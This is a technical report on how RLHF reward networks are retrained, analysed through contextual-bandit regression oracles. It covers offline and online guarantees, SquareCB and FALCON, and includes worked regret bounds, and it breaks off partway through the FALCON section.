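# Offline and online regression oracles as models of neural reward-model retraining

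## The retraining loop and what a regression oracle promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, which this report calls the reward network (most papers call it a reward model), learns to predict their picks. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward network. The language model is the policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers.

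According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely run these steps only once in production, and they keep updating both the preference data and the reward network. Introductions to RLHF usually present the steps as a single pass, but *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a loop: train the reward network on the comparisons, update the policy to raise its reward score, sample new pairs of answers from the updated policy, have raters compare them, and repeat. It lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems in which this loop has proved effective.

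Much of the theory relevant to retraining loops comes from the study of bandit problems. Proofs in this field rarely analyse the network itself and instead assume a "regression oracle", a black box that supplies reward estimates of a stated accuracy. Authors use this term for assumptions of quite different strength. Engineers may retrain a reward network from time to time by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small changes to the weights, each computed from a small sample of the data. Such a network could satisfy one of these assumptions and fail another, and the theorems that apply to it depend on which ones it satisfies.

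### Four ways to retrain the reward network

The most thorough procedure is retraining from scratch on all data. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) do this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and call it "periodic RLHF". Their policy is a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, and prompts come in batches of 64. After every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, they reset the reward network to its initial weights and fit it to every comparison so far. The initial weights come from the pretrained language model, except for a randomly initialized output layer that produces the score.

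Retraining from scratch on only the latest batch also restarts the network, but it drops the older comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) treat the choice between the last dataset and all the datasets concatenated as a setting of the loop, and they start the reward network from the same base model either way. With concatenation, the compute needed for each refit grows linearly with the number of rounds.

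A warm start keeps the previous network's weights as the starting point, then trains at length, typically on old and new data together. Incremental updating also keeps the weights, but takes only a few gradient steps on each new batch and never does a full refit. The "online RLHF" of Asghari and colleagues is incremental, with one update of the reward network per batch of 64. They use it to save computation, because refitting more often improves the policy but every refit starts over. On a run of 3,200 batches, eight refits, each on all the data collected so far, would pass 14,400 batches through the reward network, compared with 3,200 for incremental updating. Periodic RLHF also retrains the policy at each refit.

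*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) already noted that theory typically requires solving the fitting problem exactly, while interactive production systems commonly make an incremental gradient update after each observation.

### The decision problem in formulas

A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, a learner observes a context $x_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ from $K$ options, and receives a reward $r_t$ for that action. The learner never finds out what the other actions would have earned, so it has to try actions to learn about them. In RLHF, the prompt is the context and the response is the action.

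Let $f^*(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, a]$ be the true mean reward. Decision regret is the reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best action for the context:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_{a} f^*(x_t, a) - f^*(x_t, a_t) \Big).$$

If this sum grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round goes to zero. Asghari and colleagues sample each token (word fragment) of a response from the five most likely tokens, which already allows about $10^{70}$ responses of 100 tokens. Each response is an action, so a bound that grows with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of actions, is useless unless the analyst restricts the choice, for example to a few sampled responses.

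Realizability is the assumption that the true reward function belongs to the class $\mathcal{F}$ that the learner fits, for instance all functions that a given network can compute:

$$f^* \in \mathcal{F}.$$

The RLHF experiments above give little reason to expect this to hold exactly. Both simulate the raters with a model much larger than the reward network. Wolf and colleagues use a judge of seven billion parameters and reward networks of 70 and 160 million. Asghari and colleagues chose a large judge so that its choices would be more complex than the models they were training. In *Bypassing the Monster*, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) show that if some function in the class lies within $\epsilon$ of the truth everywhere, regret typically rises by a term of order $\epsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, which is a fixed loss per round that more data does not remove.

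Raters give choices and not numerical rewards, so a link between the two is necessary. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a response $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$ beats a response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. These predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every response's reward for a given prompt doesn't change them, and that amount can't be learned from comparisons. Training raises the log-probability that the network assigns to the choices raters made.

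### Three guarantees

The same notation covers numerical rewards and comparisons. Let $z$ be an input, either a context with an action or a prompt with a pair of responses. Let $f^*(z)$ be the true mean of the label $y$ observed for $z$, which for a comparison is the probability that the first response is preferred. Let $\hat f$ be the function a learner fits to a batch of $n$ examples, and let $\hat f_t$ be the learner's function after the first $t-1$ examples of a stream.

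| Guarantee | Where the inputs come from | What stays small |
|---|---|---|
| (a) fresh-data | independent draws from one distribution $D$ | $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[(\hat f(z) - f^*(z))^2\big] \le \varepsilon(n)$ |
| (b) in-sample | any choice, including one based on all earlier labels and fits | $\sum_{s<t} (\hat f_t(z_s) - f^*(z_s))^2 \le \beta$, for every $t$ |
| (c) next-input | any choice, including one based on all earlier labels and fits | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat f_t(z_t) - f^*(z_t))^2 \le R(T)$ |

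These guarantees normally hold with high probability. Simchi-Levi and Xu assume the fresh-data guarantee, while Foster, Han and colleagues (2024) use the in-sample guarantee in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*. Both papers use the word "offline", which often causes confusion because only the fresh-data version needs independent data. In *Beyond UCB*, Foster and Rakhlin (2020) define an online regression oracle by the next-input guarantee. They also note that squared loss is not essential. Under realizability, a suitable bound for the log loss, on which reward networks usually train, implies the same kind of squared-error bound.

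Online learning theory more often states its results as prediction regret, the cumulative loss of a sequence of predictions minus that of the best fixed function in the class:

$$\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \big(y_t - \hat f_t(z_t)\big)^2 - \big(y_t - g(z_t)\big)^2 \Big].$$

The supremum picks out the function $g$ with the smallest total loss.

A short identity connects this to the table. For any function $f$,

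$$(f(z) - y)^2 - (f^*(z) - y)^2 = (f(z) - f^*(z))^2 - 2\,(f(z) - f^*(z))(y - f^*(z)).$$

The last term averages to zero because $y - f^*(z)$ is noise with mean zero given $z$. Apart from noise, then, a prediction's excess loss over $f^*$ equals its squared distance from $f^*$. So if realizability holds, a learner whose prediction regret has a small bound on every sequence also satisfies the next-input guarantee with high probability.

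The same identity explains why least squares (choosing the function with the smallest total squared error on the data) has small in-sample error even when the inputs were chosen based on earlier results. The noise term averages to zero however $z$ was chosen, provided it was chosen before the label was drawn. Over many rounds the noise mostly cancels, and a union bound extends this to every function in a finite class by adding a term of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. The least-squares fit has a training loss no higher than that of $f^*$, so its squared distance from $f^*$ on those inputs cannot exceed the remaining noise. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves a bound of $32\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$, where the error at each past context is averaged over the learner's random choice of action.

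The argument relies on the fitted model's training loss being close to the minimum. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) proves a version for infinite classes in which the total training loss may exceed the minimum by one half, or about 0.00002 per comparison over 25,600 comparisons. A larger excess directly increases the error bound but does not invalidate the argument. Real training may well exceed the minimum by more than this. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) points out that practitioners often need to prevent overfitting, with regularization or early stopping, instead of minimizing the training loss exactly.

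For a finite class, the best rates in the table are almost the same, but different learners achieve them. The expected error on fresh data is of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, and the two cumulative errors are of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ in total. Least squares provides the fresh-data and in-sample guarantees, but Foster, Han and colleagues report that applying it directly to the next-input problem yields only vacuous bounds. The classical method that works for that problem, exponential weights, maintains a separate weight for every function in the class, which is infeasible for a neural network.

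The next-input guarantee differs from the others because the learner commits to $\hat f_t$ before $z_t$ arrives, and the error at $z_t$ counts even if nothing like it occurred before. In the fresh-data guarantee, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so an input that this distribution never produces adds nothing to the error. The in-sample guarantee covers only inputs already in the data. Suppose a reward network's comparisons all involved short answers, and it scores short answers perfectly and long ones absurdly. It satisfies (a) and (b) with zero error. Under (c), the first long answer adds to the total error, and so does every later one until the network has learned to score them. The next-input guarantee allows wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs as long as the total error over the whole run stays below $R(T)$.

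Rare inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. If long answers make up 1% of the training distribution, a model with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ can have an average squared error of $100\varepsilon$ on long answers. If a policy then writes long answers 90% of the time, the average squared error on its answers could be $90\varepsilon$.

### How the loop chooses its own data

Policy training tends to cause that shift from 1% to 90%. The training algorithm moves the policy towards whatever the reward network scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Wolf and colleagues describe how the optimized policy then generates answers unlike those in the comparison data, so the reward network has to score inputs outside its training distribution. The same policy also writes the next answers for raters to compare, so errors in the reward network influence the data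 used to correct them.

In one of Asghari and colleagues' algorithms, the link is even tighter. The policy generates sixteen answers to a prompt, and 100 extra output networks attached to the reward network each predict the winner of every possible pair. The algorithm sends the rater (simulated in their experiments) the pair on which these predictions disagree most, so the choice of every query depends on the reward network's uncertainty. Simchi-Levi and Xu regard this kind of dependence as unavoidable in general, since an efficient learner uses the same actions to gather information and to earn reward.

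Periodic retraining restores some independence. The policy is fixed between refits, so if the prompts are drawn independently, the comparisons collected in that period are also independent, given all earlier data. A network fitted only to the latest batch therefore meets the data condition of the fresh-data guarantee, but only for the policy that wrote those answers, not for the one that training produces next. This is why FALCON+, a bandit algorithm by Simchi-Levi and Xu that holds its reward estimate fixed within each block of rounds, refits on only the latest block. Pooling every batch breaks the independence, because later policies depend on earlier labels, and leaves only the in-sample argument.

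The way prompts arrive matters, as well as the way answers are chosen. In *Taming the Monster Every Context*, Qin and Zhang (2026) call the offline assumption milder because offline regression has more known guarantees and simpler algorithms. They add that the bandit results built on it have required independent contexts, which here are the prompts. The shuffled list of prompts that Asghari and colleagues use comes close to meeting this requirement. Prompts from users of a deployed assistant probably don't, because users bring new tasks as the assistant improves.

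### What the oracle does in a proof

The simplest regret proof of this kind is for $\epsilon$-greedy. Under this rule, the learner picks a random action with a small probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest predicted reward, $\hat a_t$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives the proof in three steps.

1. The predicted reward of $\hat a_t$ is at least that of the truly best action. The reward lost by choosing $\hat a_t$ is therefore at most the prediction error at $\hat a_t$ plus the prediction error at the best action.
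2. Random exploration gives every action a probability of at least $\eta/K$. Those two errors together are then at most $\sqrt{2K/\eta}$ times the root of the mean squared error under the learner's own action probabilities $p_t$.
3. Summing over rounds and adding the cost of exploration gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\eta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_t}\big[(\hat f_t(x_t,a) - f^*(x_t,a))^2\big]} + \eta T.$$

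The sum under the root is the next-input error, averaged over the learner's random choice of action. The oracle assumption bounds this sum by $R(T)$, and choosing the best $\eta$ then gives regret of order $K^{1/3} T^{2/3} R(T)^{1/3}$. The proof uses no other property of the oracle. Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB algorithm replaces $\epsilon$-greedy with a better exploration rule, inverse gap weighting, and uses the oracle's error bound in the same way.

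The substitution fails with only the in-sample guarantee, because that guarantee bounds the error of $\hat f_t$ at $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$, while the sum contains its error at round $t$. The monograph calls this a mismatch and shows that it is controllable for linear reward functions but not in general. The fresh-data guarantee does not fit into the formula either, unless the learner's choices in round $t$ follow the distribution behind the training data. A proof that starts from the fresh-data guarantee needs an extra argument about how exploration in earlier rounds covers later choices.

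An oracle theorem guarantees small regret only if the regression error is small in the stated sense. The difficulties specific to neural networks all lie in whether that condition holds. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) is typical. It gives explicit error rates for finite and linear classes, notes that in practice the oracle may be a neural network trained by online gradient descent, and then treats the oracle as a black box. Simchi-Levi and Xu similarly note that for offline oracles the learner may use SGD, since $\varepsilon(n)$ already includes the optimization error. That is correct, but it leaves open how large $\varepsilon(n)$ is for any particular network.

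"The network trains well" could refer to several measurements, so it does not establish that the condition holds. A low training loss is evidence for the in-sample guarantee, but weak evidence if the network is large enough to memorize its labels. A low loss on a held-out part of a batch supports the fresh-data guarantee for the policy that produced the batch. The measurement closest to the next-input guarantee is the next-step loss, which is the loss on each new comparison before the network trains on it, but it covers only the one sequence of inputs that the run produced. Rater noise makes all of these losses harder to interpret. Where the true reward gap is 1, even a perfect reward network has an average log loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The guarantees concern only the excess over that floor, which nobody observes directly.

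## SquareCB: exploration with an online regression oracle

The $\epsilon$-greedy rule wastes much of its exploration because, when it explores, it tries poor actions as often as promising ones. SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduce in *Beyond UCB*, tries actions with lower predicted rewards less often. With a good oracle, its decision regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$.

SquareCB takes its rule for setting the probabilities from *Associative Reinforcement Learning Using Linear Probabilistic Concepts* (Abe and Long, 1999), which applied it to linear reward functions two decades earlier. Foster and Rakhlin credit that paper with essentially the first formulation of the contextual bandit problem, and remark that later researchers seem to have forgotten its technique. SquareCB keeps the rule but replaces the linear predictor with an arbitrary online regression oracle, and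 Foster and Rakhlin found that most of the original proof still worked.

The "UCB" in their title stands for upper confidence bound, the more popular approach. A UCB algorithm keeps every function that fits the past data nearly as well as the best one, and takes the action with the highest reward under any of them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* describes a class of functions on which this performs badly. There are $N$ contexts and two actions, and the good action always earns 1/2 while the bad one always earns 0. The class contains this true function and $N$ alternatives. Each alternative differs from the true function in a single context, where it gives the bad action a reward of 1 and the good action 0. Data from other contexts cannot rule that alternative out, so the algorithm tries the bad action once in every new context and loses $N/2$ in total.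 SquareCB's regret depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, so it can handle large classes of this kind.

### The algorithm

Rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner sees the context $x_t$, and the oracle predicts a reward $\hat y_a = \hat f_t(x_t, a)$ for each of the $K$ actions, using only data from earlier rounds.
2. The learner finds the action $b$ with the highest prediction. Every other action gets the probability
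$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat y_b - \hat y_a)},$$
and $b$ gets whatever probability remains.
3. The learner draws $a_t$ from these probabilities and observes the reward $r_t$.
4. The oracle updates on the example $(x_t, a_t, r_t)$.

The formula in step 2 is called inverse gap weighting. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how sharply the probabilities fall as the predicted gap grows. Suppose actions A, B and C have predicted rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. With $\gamma = 10$, action B gets $1/(3 + 10 \times 0.1) = 1/4$, action C gets $1/(3 + 10 \times 0.5) = 1/8$, and action A gets the remaining 5/8.

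| Action | Predicted reward | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.904 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.077 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.019 |

Some papers replace $K$ in the formula with a number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and replace $\gamma$ with $2\gamma$. These changes mainly affect the constants in the theorems.

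### The per-round inequality

Write $f^*_a$ for the true mean reward of action $a$ in the current context, and $a^*$ for the truly best action. Foster and Rakhlin prove that inverse gap weighting always satisfies

$$\underbrace{\sum_a p_a\,(f^*_{a^*} - f^*_a)}_{\text{expected regret this round}} \;\le\; \frac{2K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4} \underbrace{\sum_a p_a\,(\hat y_a - f^*_a)^2}_{\text{expected squared error}}.$$

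To see why, let $u_a = \hat y_b - \hat y_a$ be the predicted gap of action $a$. The expected regret splits exactly into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_a p_a u_a}_{\text{exploration}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{a \ne a^*} p_a (\hat y_a - f^*_a)}_{\text{overrating other actions}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1 - p_{a^*})(f^*_{a^*} - \hat y_{a^*}) - u_{a^*}}_{\text{underrating the best action}}.$$

Exploration costs at most $(K-1)/\gamma$, because each action other than $b$ contributes $u_a/(K + \gamma u_a)$, which is less than $1/\gamma$.

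The inequality $z \le \frac{\gamma}{4} z^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}$, which holds for every number $z$, bounds both error parts. Applying it to each overrated action gives that action's share of the squared error, plus terms that sum to at most $1/\gamma$ over all such actions. Applying a weighted version to the best action gives its share of the squared error plus $\frac{1}{\gamma p_{a^*}} - u_{a^*}$.

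The form of the rule matters in this last expression. If $a^*$ is not the action with the highest prediction, then $1/p_{a^*} = K + \gamma u_{a^*}$, so

$$\frac{1}{\gamma p_{a^*}} - u_{a^*} = \frac{K}{\gamma} + u_{a^*} - u_{a^*} = \frac{K}{\gamma}.$$

The gap cancels. If $a^*$ has the highest prediction, its probability is at least $1/K$ and the same bound holds. Adding the terms gives a bound of $2K/\gamma$.

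In the example above, suppose that the predictions for A and B are right but C earns 0.9 instead of the predicted 0.3. With $\gamma = 100$, the learner mostly takes A, and its expected regret is 0.106. It takes C only once in 53 rounds on average, but the squared error is then 0.36, so the right-hand side is $0.06 + 0.17 = 0.23$. If the oracle keeps underrating the best action, its measured error grows, because the learner keeps trying that action.

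The inequality holds for any predictions and any true rewards. It does not depend on the function class or on past rounds, so all generalization across contexts must come from the oracle.

### Where the proof needs adaptive inputs

Summing the inequality over the run bounds the total expected regret by

$$\frac{2KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_a p_{t,a} \big(\hat f_t(x_t, a) - f^*(x_t, a)\big)^2 .$$

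The inner sum averages over every action the learner might have taken in round $t$. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* points out that an oracle's guarantee covers only the actions taken. Foster and Rakhlin use a concentration inequality to extend the guarantee to the average. The oracle produces $\hat f_t$ before the learner draws $a_t$, so the error at the action taken is an unbiased sample of the average. If $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T)$ is the oracle's bound on prediction regret, the double sum is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T) + 16\log(2/\delta)$ with high probability.

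This substitution is the step that requires a guarantee for adaptively chosen actions. The oracle's input in round $t$ is the pair $(x_t, a_t)$. The learner draws $a_t$ from probabilities that depend on $\hat f_t$, which depends on all the earlier actions and rewards. The oracle's predictions therefore affect the inputs on which it must predict well. A bound that holds only for independent inputs, or for inputs fixed in advance, does not cover this case. If the contexts are drawn independently, the guarantee need not cover adversarial contexts, but it must still cover adaptive actions. In 2020 it was an open question whether an offline oracle could give optimal regret. Simchi-Levi and Xu later showed, with a different analysis, that their algorithm FALCON achieves optimal regret with an offline oracle when the contexts are independent.

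After the substitution, and with an allowance for luck in the draws of actions and rewards, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \frac{2KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T) + 4\gamma \log(2/\delta) + \sqrt{2T\log(2/\delta)} .$$

A large $\gamma$ reduces the cost of exploration and increases the cost of prediction errors. Choosing $\gamma = \sqrt{KT / (\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T) + \log(2/\delta))}$ gives Theorem 1 of the paper. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

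$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 4\sqrt{KT \cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T)} + 8\sqrt{KT\log(2/\delta)} .$$

This choice requires knowing $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T)$ in advance. Nobody knows it for a typical neural network, so engineers would have to tune $\gamma$ by trial and error. Moderate mistakes do little harm, because halving or doubling $\gamma$ from the value at which the exploration and prediction-error terms are equal raises their sum by only a quarter.

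The sum is also useful before the substitution. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* stresses that a bound of this form holds on every run, for any $\gamma$, with the squared error that actually occurred. A network with no worst-case guarantee therefore still leads to low regret on any run where its next-input error is small. The worst-case guarantee lets us promise low regret before the run begins.

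### Two versions of the oracle assumption

Theorem 1 holds under either of two assumptions. Assumption 2a bounds prediction regret on every sequence of inputs and outcomes, including outcomes that no fixed reward function could have produced. Assumption 2b is the next-input guarantee, which requires realizability and measures error against the true function $f^*$. Assumption 2b is weaker because, under realizability, it follows from 2a with high probability.

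The difference matters for models with a nonlinear output function, such as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the mean outcome is $\sigma(\langle \theta^*, z \rangle)$, where $z$ is a feature vector, $\theta^*$ is an unknown weight vector and $\sigma$ is a known increasing function. The squared loss is then generally not convex in the weights, so the standard regret bound for gradient descent, which would establish 2a, does not apply. Foster and Rakhlin show that a simple update still satisfies 2b. After each outcome $y$, it moves the weights by a small multiple of $-(\sigma(\langle\theta, z\rangle) - y)\,z$, then projects them back onto the unit ball if they have left it. Its total squared error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the number of features.

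### The bound in numbers

Take $K = 10$ actions, $T = 100{,}000$ rounds, a class of $10^6$ functions and $\delta = 0.05$. An oracle with prediction regret of at most $2\log|\mathcal F|$, which is 27.6 here, gives a main term of

$$4\sqrt{10 \times 100{,}000 \times 27.6} \approx 21{,}000 .$$

The confidence term adds about 15,000, bringing the total to 36,000, which is over a third of the worst possible regret of 100,000. Some of that total comes from rounding in the theorem. With $\gamma \approx 179$, the four-term bound above gives about 17,000, or 0.17 per round. A run 100 times as long has ten times the regret, or 0.017 per round. The size of the class matters much less. Going from a million functions to a trillion doubles the prediction regret and raises the main term by 41%.

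The growth rate of prediction regret has a much larger effect. The table gives the main term divided by $T$, still for ten actions.

| Prediction regret | Main term per round, $T = 10^5$ | Main term per round, $T = 10^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| $27.6$ | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| $0.01\,T$ | 1.26 | 1.26 |

If prediction regret grows like $\sqrt T$, as it does for online gradient descent on linear functions, decision regret grows like $T^{3/4}$. These rates hold for any number of features, and each gradient update takes time proportional to that number. Abe, Biermann and Long (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning with Immediate Rewards and Linear Hypotheses*, had already obtained $T^{3/4}$ for rewards of 0 or 1. Foster and Rakhlin report that the 2003 paper also showed that no algorithm can improve on this rate when there are many features. They find that $T^{3/4}$ is also the best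 possible rate for neural networks with suitably bounded weights. That result concerns how much data the problem requires and does not show that SGD achieves the rate.

If prediction regret grows in proportion to $T$, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. For example, an average squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the predicted reward, which many engineers would accept. With ten actions, the theorem's bound on the loss per round is then greater than 1, which is already the most any learner can lose. Sharper constants would bring the bound below 1, but it would still not shrink as $T$ grows.

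SquareCB's contribution to these rates is hard to improve. For bandits without contexts, an oracle can have prediction regret of $\log K$, yet every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem. A method that works with every oracle must therefore incur roughly the factor $\sqrt K$. Having one clearly best action doesn't help in general. Foster and Rakhlin construct a class of about $\sqrt{2T}$ functions, with noiseless rewards and a best action that is always better by 1/4, on which any algorithm can have expected regret of at least $\sqrt T/16$.

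If a language model chooses among sixteen sampled answers per prompt, as in one of Asghari and colleagues' algorithms, $\sqrt K$ is only 4. Regret is then measured against the best of those sixteen, so the theorem's bound can hold even if all of the policy's samples are poor.

### Exponential weights as the oracle

The figure of $2\log|\mathcal F|$ comes from exponential weights. This method gives every function $g$ in the class a weight that shrinks as its errors add up:

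$$P_t(g) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_{s<t} (g(z_s) - y_s)^2\Big).$$

For the next input $z_t$, it combines the predictions of all the functions into one number $\hat y_t$ that satisfies, for every possible outcome $y$ between 0 and 1,

$$(\hat y_t - y)^2 \le -2\log \sum_{g} P_t(g)\, e^{-\frac12 (g(z_t) - y)^2} .$$

For squared loss such a number always exists. To prove the regret bound, let $W_t$ be the sum of the unnormalized weights after $t$ outcomes, so that $W_0 = |\mathcal F|$. At the outcome that occurs, the right-hand side equals $-2\log(W_t/W_{t-1})$. Summing over rounds cancels the intermediate terms, so the total loss is at most $2\log|\mathcal F| - 2\log W_T$. Since $W_T$ is at least the weight of the best single function, $-2\log W_T$ is at most that function's total loss. The method therefore loses at most $2\log|\mathcal F|$ more than the best function on any sequence.

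The argument does not depend on where the inputs came from, so the method works with adaptive actions. However, it can require a lot of computation. In the example above, predicting ten rewards per round with each of a million functions takes $10^{12}$ evaluations over the run. Some classes have more efficient methods. For linear functions of $d$ features, an efficient least-squares method with a correction for the next input has prediction regret of order $d\log(T/d)$.

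The class of functions that a neural network can compute is far larger. The smaller of Wolf and colleagues' reward networks has 70 million parameters. If each takes 16 bits, the class is finite, with $\log|\mathcal F|$ of about 780 million. Even if someone could run exponential weights on this class, the main term of the regret bound for ten actions would exceed the trivial bound $T$ for about the first 250 billion rounds. In practice, networks need far fewer labels than the size of the class suggests, but a useful guarantee would have to rest on some other property of the network.

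### What the online assumption buys

This strong assumption lets SquareCB work without any assumption about how contexts arise. An adversary may choose each context after seeing everything the learner has done. Changes in the prompts that users send a deployed assistant are a mild case, and the theorem still applies to them as long as the oracle's guarantee holds.

The same modularity makes the algorithm easy to extend and to run. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* adds a second oracle that predicts the cost of each action, and applies inverse gap weighting to a changing mixture of reward and cost. If each oracle's total squared error is at most $U_T$, both the regret and the total constraint violation grow roughly like $\sqrt{T U_T}$ under suitable conditions on the benchmark policy. SquareCB needs to store past data only if its oracle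 does, whereas earlier general-purpose algorithms with optimal guarantees kept the whole dataset in memory. SquareCB is now included in the Vowpal Wabbit library, which Microsoft's Azure Personalizer uses, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* lists uses of the algorithm or its action rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

Regret also grows only gradually when realizability fails. If the class comes only within $\epsilon$ of the true mean reward, Foster and Rakhlin prove that SquareCB's expected regret rises by at most $5\epsilon\sqrt K\,T$. For ten actions and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is at most 0.16 per round, or about sixteen times $\epsilon$. The result requires a smaller $\gamma$, which means more exploration, and choosing $\gamma$ requires an estimate of $\epsilon$. The result also relies on Assumption 2a, since 2b only makes sense if the true function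 is in the class. Misspecification is therefore a practical reason to want an oracle that can handle arbitrary outcomes.

### What a reward network would have to do after each label

To serve as SquareCB's oracle, a reward network would have to update on each label before the next query and keep the total of its errors on each next input small compared with $T$, for any sequence of queries. Correcting the latest mistake is not enough if the update worsens predictions on older kinds of answer, because those errors count when such answers return.

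Even a complete refit after every label does not guarantee this. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a counterexample under a loss that counts mistakes. The class contains only the constants 0 and 1, and the labels alternate, starting with 1. A learner that refits to all past labels and breaks ties by predicting 0 is wrong in every round. Either constant would have been wrong in only half the rounds, so prediction regret is $T/2$.

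That sequence violates Assumption 2a, but refitting can violate 2b as well. In the class that defeats UCB, a rival whose special context has not yet appeared fits all the data perfectly, so a refit may return it. An adversary can then present that context, and can do this $N$ times. The squared error is at least 1/4 each time, so the total is at least $N/4$, while exponential weights would keep the total below $2\log(N+1)$. Real networks do not break ties in such an unfavorable way, and these examples do not show that any particular network fails.

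Freezing the network between refits makes the worst-case error much larger. Asghari and colleagues' periodic version refits after every 25,600 comparisons. If the new policy favours a kind of answer on which the network's predicted preference is off by 0.2, each comparison adds 0.04 to the squared error, for a total of 1,024 before the next refit. The total error budget in the worked example was only 27.6. Their incremental version updates after 64 comparisons, when the same mistake has added about 2.6, although a single update may not fully correct it.

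A reward network can serve as an online oracle if engineers freeze every layer except the last, which makes the reward a linear function of fixed features. The Bradley-Terry probability is then $\sigma(\langle\theta, z\rangle)$, where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' features and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The update that satisfies Assumption 2b is, up to a constant factor, an ordinary gradient step on the log loss. One such step per comparison, with a suitable step size and a limit on the size of the weights, therefore gives total squared error of order $\sqrt T$, provided that the true preferences have this form. Training the other layers changes the features during the run, so the proof no longer applies. Results for training all layers depend on extreme width, which keeps the features almost fixed.

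## FALCON: exploration with an offline oracle refitted each epoch

An offline oracle demands much less of a reward network, because the network doesn't have to be updated between labels. For years it was unclear whether an offline oracle was enough for optimal regret. Regressor Elimination, an algorithm from 2012, had optimal regret for any finite class, but it went through every function in the class in every round. RegCB, which Foster, Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, replaced this enumeration with calls to a least-squares oracle. Simchi-Levi and Xu cite experiments in which RegCB worked best overall among the methods of the time, but they also report that its regret can grow linearly with $T$ in the worst case.

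RegCB's weakness is its confidence bounds. It needs an interval of plausible rewards for each action in the current context, and these intervals must shrink in every context. An offline guarantee only limits the average error over contexts, so a function can fit very well overall and still be badly wrong in the current one. The class with $N$ contexts on which UCB fails is built from such functions.

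Simchi-Levi and Xu posted their solution in 2020, and *Mathematics of Operations Research* accepted it in 2021. Their algorithm, FALCON, chooses actions by inverse gap weighting, as SquareCB does, but its predictions come from an offline regression oracle refitted each epoch instead of an online oracle updated every round.

### FALCON and FALCON+

FALCON divides the run into epochs. Epoch $m$ covers rounds $\tau_{m-1}+1$ to $\tau_m$, and it starts with two updates.

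1. The oracle fits $\hat f_m$ by ordinary least squares to all the data so far.
2. The learner sets
$$\gamma_m = \frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\frac{K\,\tau_{m-1}}{\log\big(|\mathcal F|\, m \log(\tau_{m-1})/\delta\big)}} .$$

For the rest of the epoch, the learner applies inverse gap weighting with this $\gamma_m$ to the predictions of $\hat f_m$. $\gamma_m$ grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the learner explores a lot at first and less later, whereas SquareCB can use one fixed $\gamma$ throughout. The fit includes no uncertainty bonus and does not reweight examples.

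Theorem 1 covers finite classes that contain the true reward function, rewards between 0 and 1, and contexts drawn independently from one distribution. The first epoch may have at most two rounds, and no epoch may end more than twice as late as the one before it ($\tau_m \le 2\tau_{m-1}$). With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{K T \log\big(|\mathcal F|\, m(T)/\delta\big)},$$

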